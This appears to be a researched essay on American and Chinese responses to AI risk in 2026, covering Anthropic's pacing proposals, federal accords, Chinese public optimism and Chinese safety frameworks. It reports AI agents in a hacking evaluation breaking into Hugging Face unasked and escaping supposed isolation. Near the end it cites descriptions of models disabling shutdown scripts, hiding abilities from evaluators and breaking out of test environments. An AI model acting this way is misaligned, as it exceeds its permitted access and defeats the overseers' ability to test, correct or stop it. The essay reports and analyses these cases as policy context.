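Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Dario Amodei still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do cheat and deceive, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

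*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, but Altman and Hassabis were supporting a slowdown in a race that their own companies were trying to win.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that builds better AI. Amodei rejected a halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture" too, according to Axios.

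The accusation is worth taking seriously because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rules that need large compliance teams are easier for big companies to follow. Karpf also distrusts Amodei, but for a different reason. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but he thinks the companies running it shouldn't be the ones to police it. The support from Altman and Musk makes it less likely that the plan favours Anthropic alone, though it might still favour all the leading companies over newcomers. Even if Amodei is acting out of self-interest, his warning could still be true, and his proposals would restrict Anthropic's own fastest route to better models.

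### What changed their minds

The most dramatic incident came in July, shortly before the employees' letter. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

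Amodei gives this as one of two reasons for changing his position. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason is that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer.

The incident can't be the whole explanation. The employees' statement is about the automation of AI research and doesn't mention Hugging Face. In June, before the attack, Amodei (2026) had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the modest measures safety advocates had settled for, such as transparency laws, were not enough. He also said that policymakers had found it hard to take AI seriously while it looked like another consumer app. The incident probably gave people who were already worried a reason to speak in public and made their fears easier for others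 to believe.

None of them had to give up optimism first. Amodei opens his September essay with the hope that AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Andreessen uses the same hope to argue against any delay.

### Federal policy now

The White House responded to the new mood with a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Trump has told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that they agreed to protect against AI gaining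 unintended access to computer systems, as had happened at Hugging Face. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

Trump issued an executive order on the same day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also promised to support more data centres, five weeks before voters in many places rejected them.

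The accord is still a major change from the Paris speech. In early 2025 the administration was reluctant to discuss safety at all, but by late 2026 it was asking companies for audits. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But no federal law requires companies to keep these promises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

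Policy towards China is less settled. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although the White House had just set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. In November he said that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. In Transformer's view, this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it.

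### Why the public didn't become optimistic

The large rise in American worry about AI that Pew recorded came before Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023, so accelerationists were not trying to win over a neutral public. The New Atlantis describes e/acc as a response to existing hostility, including hostility inside the industry. Andreessen's first complaint, that "we are being lied to" about technology, suggests that he felt outnumbered.

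Accelerationists also wrote mainly for people who build and fund technology. Shareholders in AI companies gain if those companies grow quickly, but a 22-year-old looking for a first job is more likely to notice that employers are hiring fewer beginners. Andreessen answers that free markets guarantee high employment whatever machines can do, but 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and his theory doesn't help them pay next year's rent. Similarly, people who live near data centres face the drawbacks immediately, while the cures for diseases are still only promised.

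Political leaders did not persuade even a sympathetic audience. Republicans are more likely than other Americans to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but Gallup found that the share who do fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, while a president of their own party was promoting the technology. Surveys cannot show whether the fall would have been larger without his support.

The elite also became divided. By the autumn of 2026 the White House was saying that the country must press ahead, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that it should slow down. The executives' warnings came too late to have caused the public's worry, but they made it harder to dismiss as ignorance. The accelerationists had not needed majority public support to gain access to government, but after November's elections they will need the consent of Congress, which their campaign money failed to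 secure.

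## Why the Chinese public is hopeful about AI

China's leaders promote AI at least as hard as President Trump does, and most of their public seems to agree with them. Promotion probably isn't the only reason, since Trump's promotion didn't persuade Americans. Writers on China also point to a national memory of defeat, decades of rising living standards, censorship, useful apps and hopeful science fiction. In the magazine Asterisk, Zilan Qian (2026) suggests that surveys may be recording fear of being left behind as enthusiasm.

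### The memory of falling behind

Chinese pupils learn in compulsory history lessons that the Qing dynasty closed the country off, missed the Industrial Revolution and then lost wars to the Europeans and the Japanese. The moral is "those who fall behind get beaten", which Mao Zedong adapted in 1956 from words Stalin used in 1931. In *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, published in The Ideas Letter, Selina Xu argues that many Chinese people therefore think a country either masters new technology or falls victim to someone else's. When the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke in 2025 of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, Xu was reminded of the opium trade.

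Chinese rulers didn't always draw this lesson. According to *Technological Progress in Chinese Political Culture* in American Affairs, Qing officials in the 1860s bought Western guns and ships but wanted to keep their Confucian institutions. In 1895 they lost a war to Japan, which had a fleet half the size of theirs but had also changed its institutions. Only after this defeat did reformers such as the translator Yan Fu persuade educated people that history could keep moving forward, rather than alternating between order and disorder as tradition taught.

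This history counts against explanations based on ancient culture. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (Liu and Tan, 2026) argues that the Chinese public accepts state-led technology because of a "Sage-King" tradition of looking to wise rulers to lead people towards an ideal society. But the Qing court had at least as strong a claim to that tradition, and it resisted reform for decades. The tradition might explain why people trust their leaders, but it doesn't explain why they are now hopeful about AI.

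The memory of defeat is a better explanation, but it mainly gives people a reason to want a strong national AI industry. Someone can want that and still dislike the chatbot their employer makes them use. Indonesians, who learn a different national history, were about as excited about AI products in 2025 as Chinese people were. Researchers could test the explanation by surveying people in China to see whether those who feel the old humiliations most strongly are also the most hopeful about AI, after accounting for age and income.

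### Living standards and everyday use

Many Chinese people have good personal reasons to like new technology. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025, about six times as much as the European Union had in 2023. Hundreds of millions of people went from paying in cash to paying by phone without ever owning a credit card. Middle-aged technology entrepreneurs told Xu about eating meat once a year as children and earning $10 a month as graduates.

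The share of Ipsos' Chinese respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 78% in 2022 to 85% in 2026, even though property prices have collapsed and youth unemployment is close to 17%. This hope doesn't seem to depend on how the economy is doing now. People may instead be judging AI by what technology has done for them over their lifetimes. If so, older people should be more hopeful than young people who never experienced China's earlier poverty. But students at China's top universities are very hopeful too, which is hard to explain this way.

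AI is also useful to many people. More than 600 million people in China use generative AI, according to Xu, well over twice as many as a year earlier. S&amp;P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that most consumers in the Asia-Pacific region use such tools, compared with just under half of online American adults. But Americans have become less positive about AI as they have become more familiar with it, so using AI doesn't reliably make people like it. Using a technology isn't always a free choice either. Someone in China who refuses to pay by phone will struggle to buy anything in most shops.

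Xu adds that China seems about a year behind the United States in AI hype. There are fewer visible AI fortunes to resent, and most people don't feel that human-level AI is close. This could explain why people in China worry less about AI, but lower expectations should also make them less excited, and the Chinese public is among the most excited in the world.

### Promotion and censorship

In September 2026, the official news agency Xinhua published the state's own explanation. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) attributes the optimism to everyday benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. It cites an unnamed survey in which 69% of Chinese people said AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Recent safeguards can't have created the optimism, because most people were already hopeful in 2022.

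Xinhua left out the state's control of the media. Ma Qianzu, who presents a current affairs show with 2 million subscribers on the video site Bilibili, says he suffers a significant deletion or suspension every three or four months. But bad news about AI does reach the public, sometimes through state media. A survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster and Tencent's research arm found that 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy (Soo, 2018, *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*). In 2025 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported widespread worry among young people about AI and jobs. Censors could still be hiding accidents and protests.

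Official messages don't always sway the public. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a 1999 hit that mentions Windows 98, as "New Bot", a song about robots. It flopped, and listeners went back to the original and left comments mourning the optimism of that time. The authorities also failed to dampen enthusiasm for OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on a person's phone or computer. They issued several security warnings, but people rushed to install it anyway.

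### Science fiction and the Industrial Party

Chinese science fiction has linked technology with national greatness from the start. In 1902 the exiled reformer Liang Qichao began a novel set in 2062, in which foreign leaders travel to Nanjing to celebrate a powerful and democratic China. Xu sees the same spirit in films based on the work of Liu Cixin, the author of *The Three-Body Problem*, in which science and huge engineering projects save humanity from extinction. American audiences, by contrast, grew up with *The Terminator*, in which an AI tries to exterminate humanity.

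The contrast between Chinese and American stories about AI is too neat. In the 2019 film of Liu's *The Wandering Earth*, a space station's computer decides that the Earth is lost and tries to abandon it, until an astronaut destroys the machine. The film was an enormous hit in China, so audiences there know the story of the disobedient computer too. Americans, meanwhile, had been watching *The Terminator* for almost forty years before their worry about AI jumped in 2023. Foreigners can also make too much of these stories. Conn points out in *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction* that "Sinofuturism", a popular label for China's supposed affinity with the future, is largely a concept applied by Western observers.

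Fiction mattered more to the "Industrial Party" (*gongyedang*), a small online movement with no formal organisation, whose members are typically young men trained in science or engineering. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Industrial Party* defines the movement by its belief that technological progress is the only real measure of social progress. Its members include communists and democrats, and supporters of both markets and planning, because they treat such choices as technical questions. They are confident in technology but equally afraid of China falling behind.

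The movement grew out of message boards in the early 2000s, where, according to Palladium's *China's Exit to Year Zero* (2021), men with technical backgrounds discussed military affairs and current events. The nationalist writer Wang Xiaodong named it the "Industrial Party" in a 2011 essay, translated by the Center for Strategic Translation as *A Study of the "Industrial Party" and the "Sentimental Party"*. Wang contrasted people who care about measurable things with a "sentimental party" that argues about art and moral values. "Let the Americans sing and dance while we smelt our iron," he wrote. He valued heavy industry far above consumer gadgets, so he saw Steve Jobs's success as a sign of American decline.

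In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Many journalists blamed China's obsession with speed. Ma, who became one of the Industrial Party's best-known voices although he rejects the label, replied that private cars kill far more people than trains, so moving passengers from rail to road would cause more deaths. His argument is sound, but it doesn't excuse poor safety on the railway. Xiao's *Conceiving Chinese Speed* describes how railway ministry officials stopped presenting speed as simply the future and began to talk about regulating risk. Chinese techno-optimism had open critics, and in this case they had some effect.

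Ma also helped to write *The Morning Star of Lingao*, the movement's favourite novel. Hundreds of people from an online forum contributed to the story, in which 500 modern Chinese travel back to the Ming dynasty and start an industrial revolution on Hainan island. In his first contribution, Ma advised the travellers to dig latrines, because disease would threaten them before politics did. The travellers rule as an elite, and the local people have no political rights.

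The Communist Party has adopted many policies the movement likes, such as self-sufficient supply chains and heavy spending on basic science, but Party leaders had their own reasons for wanting them. The movement doesn't have much loyalty to the Party either. Wang wrote that China's engineers would determine its future whatever its political system. The movement has since declined along with the construction boom, and its members were never typical of the public, so they can't account for the public's optimism.

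Ma himself is not cheerful about AI. In *First, Dig the Latrines*, an interview by Afra Wang (2026), he says that existing AI is enough to displace 99% of workers, and that the world may be 24 months from "rupture". He thinks it hardly matters whether human-level AI arrives. He believes nobody can stop the change, so he advises moving faster, and his own priority is physical exercise. A pollster who asked Ma whether people should adopt AI would probably record him as an enthusiast.

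### Chinese readings of accelerationism

The Industrial Party shares American accelerationism's faith in technology and impatience with moral objections, but Chinese scholars tend to treat accelerationism as a foreign doctrine. In *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"), Ji Weidong (2026) traces it from Nick Land, who moved to Shanghai, through the American blogger Curtis Yarvin's idea of running states like companies, to e/acc and the second Trump administration. Ji, a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, asks whether it is becoming a "Washington Consensus 2.0", a reference to the package of free-market policies that US-based institutions urged on poorer countries.

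Analysts at a Chinese state think tank are harsher. According to China Policy's *'accelerationism'*, they complain that accelerationists ignore technology's harms, leave it in the hands of a small elite and treat its effects as inevitable. The analysts want China to follow a "humanistic" logic instead of the logic of capital. China Policy suggests that their article can also be read as a veiled criticism of Beijing's own push for technological supremacy. That is a guess, but the complaint about inevitability also applies in China, where officials regularly tell people that technological progress is irreversible.

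"Accelerationist" also has other meanings in China. The National Interest's *The Accelerationists* describes anonymous gamers who think the Communist Party is leading the country to ruin and ironically cheer it on to speed up the collapse. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* uses the word for advisers who hope AI will rescue an ageing economy, a view that some Chinese academics and engineers question. These advisers want economic growth, a goal that has little in common with Verdon's "will of the universe".

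### The "last bus"

Qian's explanation starts with the mass layoffs of the 1990s. China had opened many state enterprises to market competition for the first time, and they were losing money. In 1997 the government decided to keep the strategic ones and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. Its slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999 more than 24 million people had lost state-sector jobs. In Tiexi, a district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off.

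Laid-off state workers lost much more than wages. Each had belonged to a *danwei*, or work unit, which provided housing, medical care, a pension and childcare, and often arranged dates for single employees. The government set up retraining centres and tax breaks for the unemployed, but it provided too little money, and some of that never reached the workers. One official embezzled the subsidies of 556 workers.

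The same reforms made other people rich. In the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, the economy grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. When some people were getting rich so fast, it was easy to conclude that those who failed were lazy or unskilled. Villagers in the north-east told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on neighbours who couldn't find well-paid work abroad. The state encouraged this view with talk of self-improvement, and described the reforms as historically necessary.

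Workers had no way to stop the reforms, so the only sensible response was to join the new economy before it left without them. Xiang called this a "last bus" mentality: people believe that whoever misses the present opportunity will miss everything. When another opportunity comes along, they feel the same about that one. In Qian's account, the buses have included:

- English, around 2000, when tens of thousands of people filled stadiums to shout English phrases together;
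- computer programming in the late 2010s, which drew more students than employers turned out to need;
- AI in 2023, when more than 250,000 people paid for rudimentary courses;
- OpenClaw in 2026, when pensioners, office workers and housewives queued outside technology companies to have it installed.

People who think this way might well tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Qian compares this to calling English "beneficial" because it stands for the future, even if one never speaks it. Respondents might also mean that AI is good for the country, whatever it does to them. The economist Huihua Nie has described the layoffs as surgery that the patient would have died without, and someone could approve of AI on the same grounds while expecting to lose their own job.

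Qian cites figures showing that 95% of Chinese respondents are willing to accept AI and 49% believe it will replace jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% hold both views. Qian doesn't deny that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, particularly among people who did well out of the 1990s, but argues that existing surveys can't show how much.

### Telling fear from enthusiasm

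Unlike the others, this argument explains why people in China can be both anxious about their jobs and keen on AI. In an S&P Global survey of online adults in China and the United States, about half in each country agreed that AI might replace their jobs. The two publics seem to fear losing work to AI about equally but to respond differently.

But in India two-thirds felt their jobs were at risk, and Indians are almost as positive about AI products as the Chinese. India didn't go through layoffs like China's, so people can evidently be hopeful about AI and fear for their jobs without that history. The argument also doesn't easily explain the pensioners in the OpenClaw queues, who have no jobs to lose, though they may fear being shut out of services as people without payment apps were. Another problem is that almost any result seems to fit the argument, since high enthusiasm could be hidden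 fear and high anxiety would be open fear.

Researchers could make the argument easier to test in several ways:

- **Offer a world without AI.** Ask people whether they would prefer that nobody had the technology. Someone who uses AI only to keep up with others should say yes, while someone who enjoys it should say no.
- **Remove the threat.** Ask how much people would use AI if their job and income were guaranteed. Use that comes from fear should fall.
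- **Compare regions and families.** If the layoffs taught the lesson, people whose parents lost state jobs should be quicker to adopt AI, and more anxious about it, than similar people whose parents kept theirs.
- **Separate the person from the country.** Ask whether AI will be good for "you" and, in another question, whether it will be good for "China".

The first test is probably the best, because the two motives should produce opposite results. The regional comparison is weaker, since Qian thinks the mentality has spread well beyond the north-east and across classes. In *The Quotidian and the Utopian of Techno-modernity*, Wang and Ye (2026) also find that everyday media in the southern boomtown of Shenzhen tie people's own plans to corporate and national timetables.

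### What elite students thought in 2024

In an early survey that asked about extreme risks, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University that April, through online forums open only to students there. About 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, as a less likely cause of human extinction than nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change or pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last in a very similar survey, so the ranking doesn't set Chinese students apart.

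Other answers do suggest less alarm. Only 17% of the students were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while in an American poll with similar wording 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause extinction. Yet when Corvino and Li asked which risk from AI concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The students took the idea seriously as a problem with AI, but most didn't expect it to happen.

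Half of the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans. Only 17% were worried about a threat to humanity, so at least a third must have expected superhuman AI without that worry. This counts against the idea that belief in powerful AI produces both hope and alarm, though the students may have taken "one day" to mean the distant future. In a separate Chinese survey of students and scholars in AI-related fields, most thought such AI could not arrive before 2050.

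The students were optimistic about AI but still wanted rules for it. More than 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% rejected the claim that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. They were less willing to slow down. Only 35% supported a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems and 43% opposed it, while American polls found majorities in favour. A broader Chinese poll showed the same pattern. Over 90% wanted mandatory safety and ethics rules for large models used in public services, but only 27% backed a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% backed a pause on all large models.

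The answers on regulation and cooperation match government policy, and students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have answered cautiously. The survey also covered two exceptional universities, when AI was far weaker than it is now.

### Worries since 2025 and the official response

Later Chinese surveys have been mostly about jobs. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, 72% of respondents in the 2025 *People's Daily* report were worried about good jobs and the impact of AI. Tencent's research institute surveyed more than 3,000 internet users that year, and nearly 80% feared that AI would devalue their skills. Younger respondents were the most anxious. In The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026), most of the Chinese workers interviewed admitted to some anxiety, and one designer said the only way forward was to keep learning to use AI, which is close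 to what Qian would predict.

People who advise the government have also become more worried about jobs. *China is getting worried about AI &amp; jobs* reports that in early 2024 Sheehan asked roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks over the coming decade, and they put jobs sixth. In early 2026 a similar group put jobs second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, but the result matches the change in the public surveys.

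The authorities have tried to limit job losses without slowing the adoption of AI. In 2025 labour arbitrators ruled that companies must retrain or reassign workers before replacing them with AI. Officials now describe their approach as "employment-first". Xu thinks they fear unrest if too many people lose their jobs, and expects them to step in if technology companies lay off many workers.

Self-driving cars have raised fears about livelihoods and safety. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless taxis in a letter that spread across the country, but the rollout continued. In March 2025 three students died when a Xiaomi car crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering. Within weeks regulators told carmakers to stop exaggerating the abilities of such systems in advertisements.

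The authorities have set firmer rules on fake content and AI companions. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated material, and a newer regulation bans virtual companions for minors. Companies can also face public anger directly. The streaming service iQIYI was widely criticized for licensing actors' likenesses for AI-made shows. The authorities first responded to OpenClaw with warnings, which did little to stop people from installing it.

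These complaints are about visible harms involving jobs, road safety, the use of people's faces, and children. None of them is a popular demand for protection against losing control of advanced AI. If Chinese officials take that danger seriously, the pressure has probably come from scientists and from within the state.

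## How Chinese scientists, officials and companies treat AI risk

Chinese concern about losing control of AI began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. By 2026 the Communist Party's leaders, the internet regulator and the security ministry had all warned about advanced AI. They didn't all have the same dangers in mind, and none of them had called for slower development.

### From scientists to the Politburo

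*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces this history through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. In 2021 a science ministry committee led by the policy scholar Xue Lan published ethical norms, calling for AI to stay under human control at all times.

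Regulators' more immediate worry was that AI would produce material that weakened the Party's control of information. Their binding rules of 2021 to 2023, which covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, were largely about this "content security".

In 2023, Chinese scientists worried about AI risk gained standing through contact with foreigners. That May, Chinese academics and business leaders signed a statement by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, China joined the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. Singer and colleagues think such events made AI safety a legitimate policy topic in China, though a less important one than economic growth.

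The Communist Party's leaders took up AI safety in July 2024, when they adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, so it isn't clear that they had AI escaping human control in mind. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI.

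Chinese research on these dangers has also grown. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety. Concordia, which released a new edition of the report in July 2026, counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Part of the increase is probably due to the growth of AI research in general. Most of the research groups are at universities, and nobody has published figures on how much money reaches independent researchers.

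### The leading figures

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and he trains many of the country's best students at Tsinghua University. At the World AI Conference in 2024, he compared AI to "a new species that is many, many, times more powerful than we are" and said people will certainly be eliminated if they do nothing. Yao had already signed joint warnings with Western scientists when Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter that year, which suggests that scientists in China can talk about extinction without ruining their careers.

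Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the United Nations Security Council about the risk of human extinction from AI. He also directs an institute in Beijing that appears to test Chinese models for safety. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. They proposed international emergency procedures, including suspending risky experiments and halting the use of dangerous models. But as AI Safety in China points out, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

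Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops advanced AI and studies its dangers. He argues that capability and safety should advance together, and calls this the "AI-45° Law" after the line on a graph where both rise at the same rate. In March 2026 he became chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards. AI Safety in China reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. The priorities that TC260 published a few days later were mostly about more immediate problems, such as AI agents, virtual companions and data protection.

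Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo at its study session in April 2025, which may have given him the most direct access to China's leaders. The official summary reports Xi's conclusions but not Zheng's advice, so it's impossible to tell whether the warning about "unprecedented risks" came from Zheng.

Chinese sceptics tend to put other problems ahead of catastrophic risk and seldom deny that risk outright. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that experts and people in the industry were still focused mainly on American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Some asked why the United States should lead discussion of AI safety when it has no basic federal AI law.

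The economic ministries have a stronger reason to put development first, because the government has given them targets. Its "AI+" plan aims for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The two Chinese experts whom the UN appointed to its scientific panel on AI in February 2026 also lean towards development. Song Haitao works on industrial uses of AI, and Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. But Wang has also signed a call for global cooperation on AI risks.

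### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 a group of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris AI summit. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as notable figures in building it. Fu described it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up.

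Several Chinese groups had wanted to become the national institute, and some had put up websites claiming the title. CnAISDA joined existing organisations together, so the government did not have to choose one group. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

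The association's main job is to represent China in international discussions, though it also advises the government. The next table compares it with Britain's institute, using Singer and colleagues' description from June 2025.

| | CnAISDA | Britain's institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Network of existing organisations | New government body |
| Dedicated staff | None apparent | More than 100 |
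| Separate budget | None apparent | £50 million a year |
| Testing of frontier models | Left to its members | Does its own |

A Chinese company therefore doesn't have to satisfy CnAISDA before it releases a model. Some of the association's members test models, including by checking whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests isn't always clear.

The association's name has "safety" before "development" in English, but the order is reversed in Chinese. In mid-2025 its website existed only in English. Fu has said that the government supported the association's creation, but it isn't clear which department did.

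CnAISDA's stated aims are still more ambitious than those of some other institutes. India and France announced their institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's launch document called for early warnings about systems that pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the Chinese text does too. In July 2025, the association also hosted the first plenary on AI safety at China's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

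### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who mentions "AI *anquan*" may be talking about the risk of a model resisting being switched off, a hacker stealing data or a chatbot criticising the Party.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, used the wide meaning in a September 2026 essay that listed six kinds of AI risk. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that Chen began with political security, fearing that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. His remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology.

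SCSP, an American think tank, concludes that Americans debate safety versus speed, while Chinese officials mostly weigh control against speed. When Xi says AI must stay under "human control", SCSP asks whose control he means. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further, arguing that parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

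Because *anquan* has a double meaning, counting how often official documents mention it would greatly exaggerate concern about catastrophe. A model could also pass every political test, such as refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and still help someone attack a power station. CAICT has noted that Chinese evaluations focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

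However, political control may make some safety measures easier to introduce. Chinese companies already have to assess their public chatbots for forbidden content and register them with the authorities. The government could add tests for whether a model deceives people or helps with weapons more quickly than a government that had to build such a system from scratch. Whether it does depends on how seriously officials take those dangers.

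### What the official frameworks say about loss of control

TC260 and China's national computer emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the framework.

The framework uses "loss of control" in two senses. The first is losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, so that terrorists could get it from AI. To prevent this, the framework recommends keeping sensitive material out of the training data. The second is people losing control of AI itself. An appendix on trustworthy AI lists this problem first and says that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers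 and one-click control" to stop a system immediately.

An off switch is useful only if people notice the problem in time and the system hasn't disabled the switch. The first version of the framework, from 2024, had no separate principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called its addition a "major leap", China Daily reports. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

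The framework is voluntary, but it matters in practice because standards may follow from it. Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. The first framework had already led to standards for labelling AI-generated content.

Two months later CAICT published a 58-page report that ranked loss of control much lower. The report weighed each risk by how bad it would be, how likely it was and how mature the technology was. It gave top priority to harmful risks that are already common in today's systems. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority. Loss of control of human-level AI was "medium-low", because CAICT considered it extremely serious but unlikely in the near term. The report still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

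That ranking is hard to defend on severity and likelihood alone. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI killing everyone, the expected loss would be about 8 million lives, a far greater harm than any ordinary data leak could cause. CAICT must think either that the chance is much smaller or that there is little to do about it yet. The second reason is more plausible, since researchers can't easily test safeguards for machines that don't exist, but it weakens with every advance in AI.

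CAICT had better evidence about hacking. When it tested 15 Chinese coding models, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

The framework and the report don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can list a risk and still give it a low priority. The difference may also reflect who wrote them. The Cyberspace Administration is a regulator, whereas CAICT's parent ministry also promotes industry. CAICT has since paid more attention to extreme risks. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

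TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) is much more direct about runaway AI. The preface says that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people should watch whether they will lose control of its speed and direction. One passage describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of test environments and into real systems. The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier.

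The same document calls the development of AI the "first priority". Its list of risks includes foreign countries cutting off the supply of chips and software, which shows how broad *anquan* is. Like its predecessor, the document isn't binding. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct.

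Some Chinese legal scholars want the government to have the power to act on these warnings. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival. He made the proposal while arguing for a general AI law, which the legislature doesn't currently treat as urgent.

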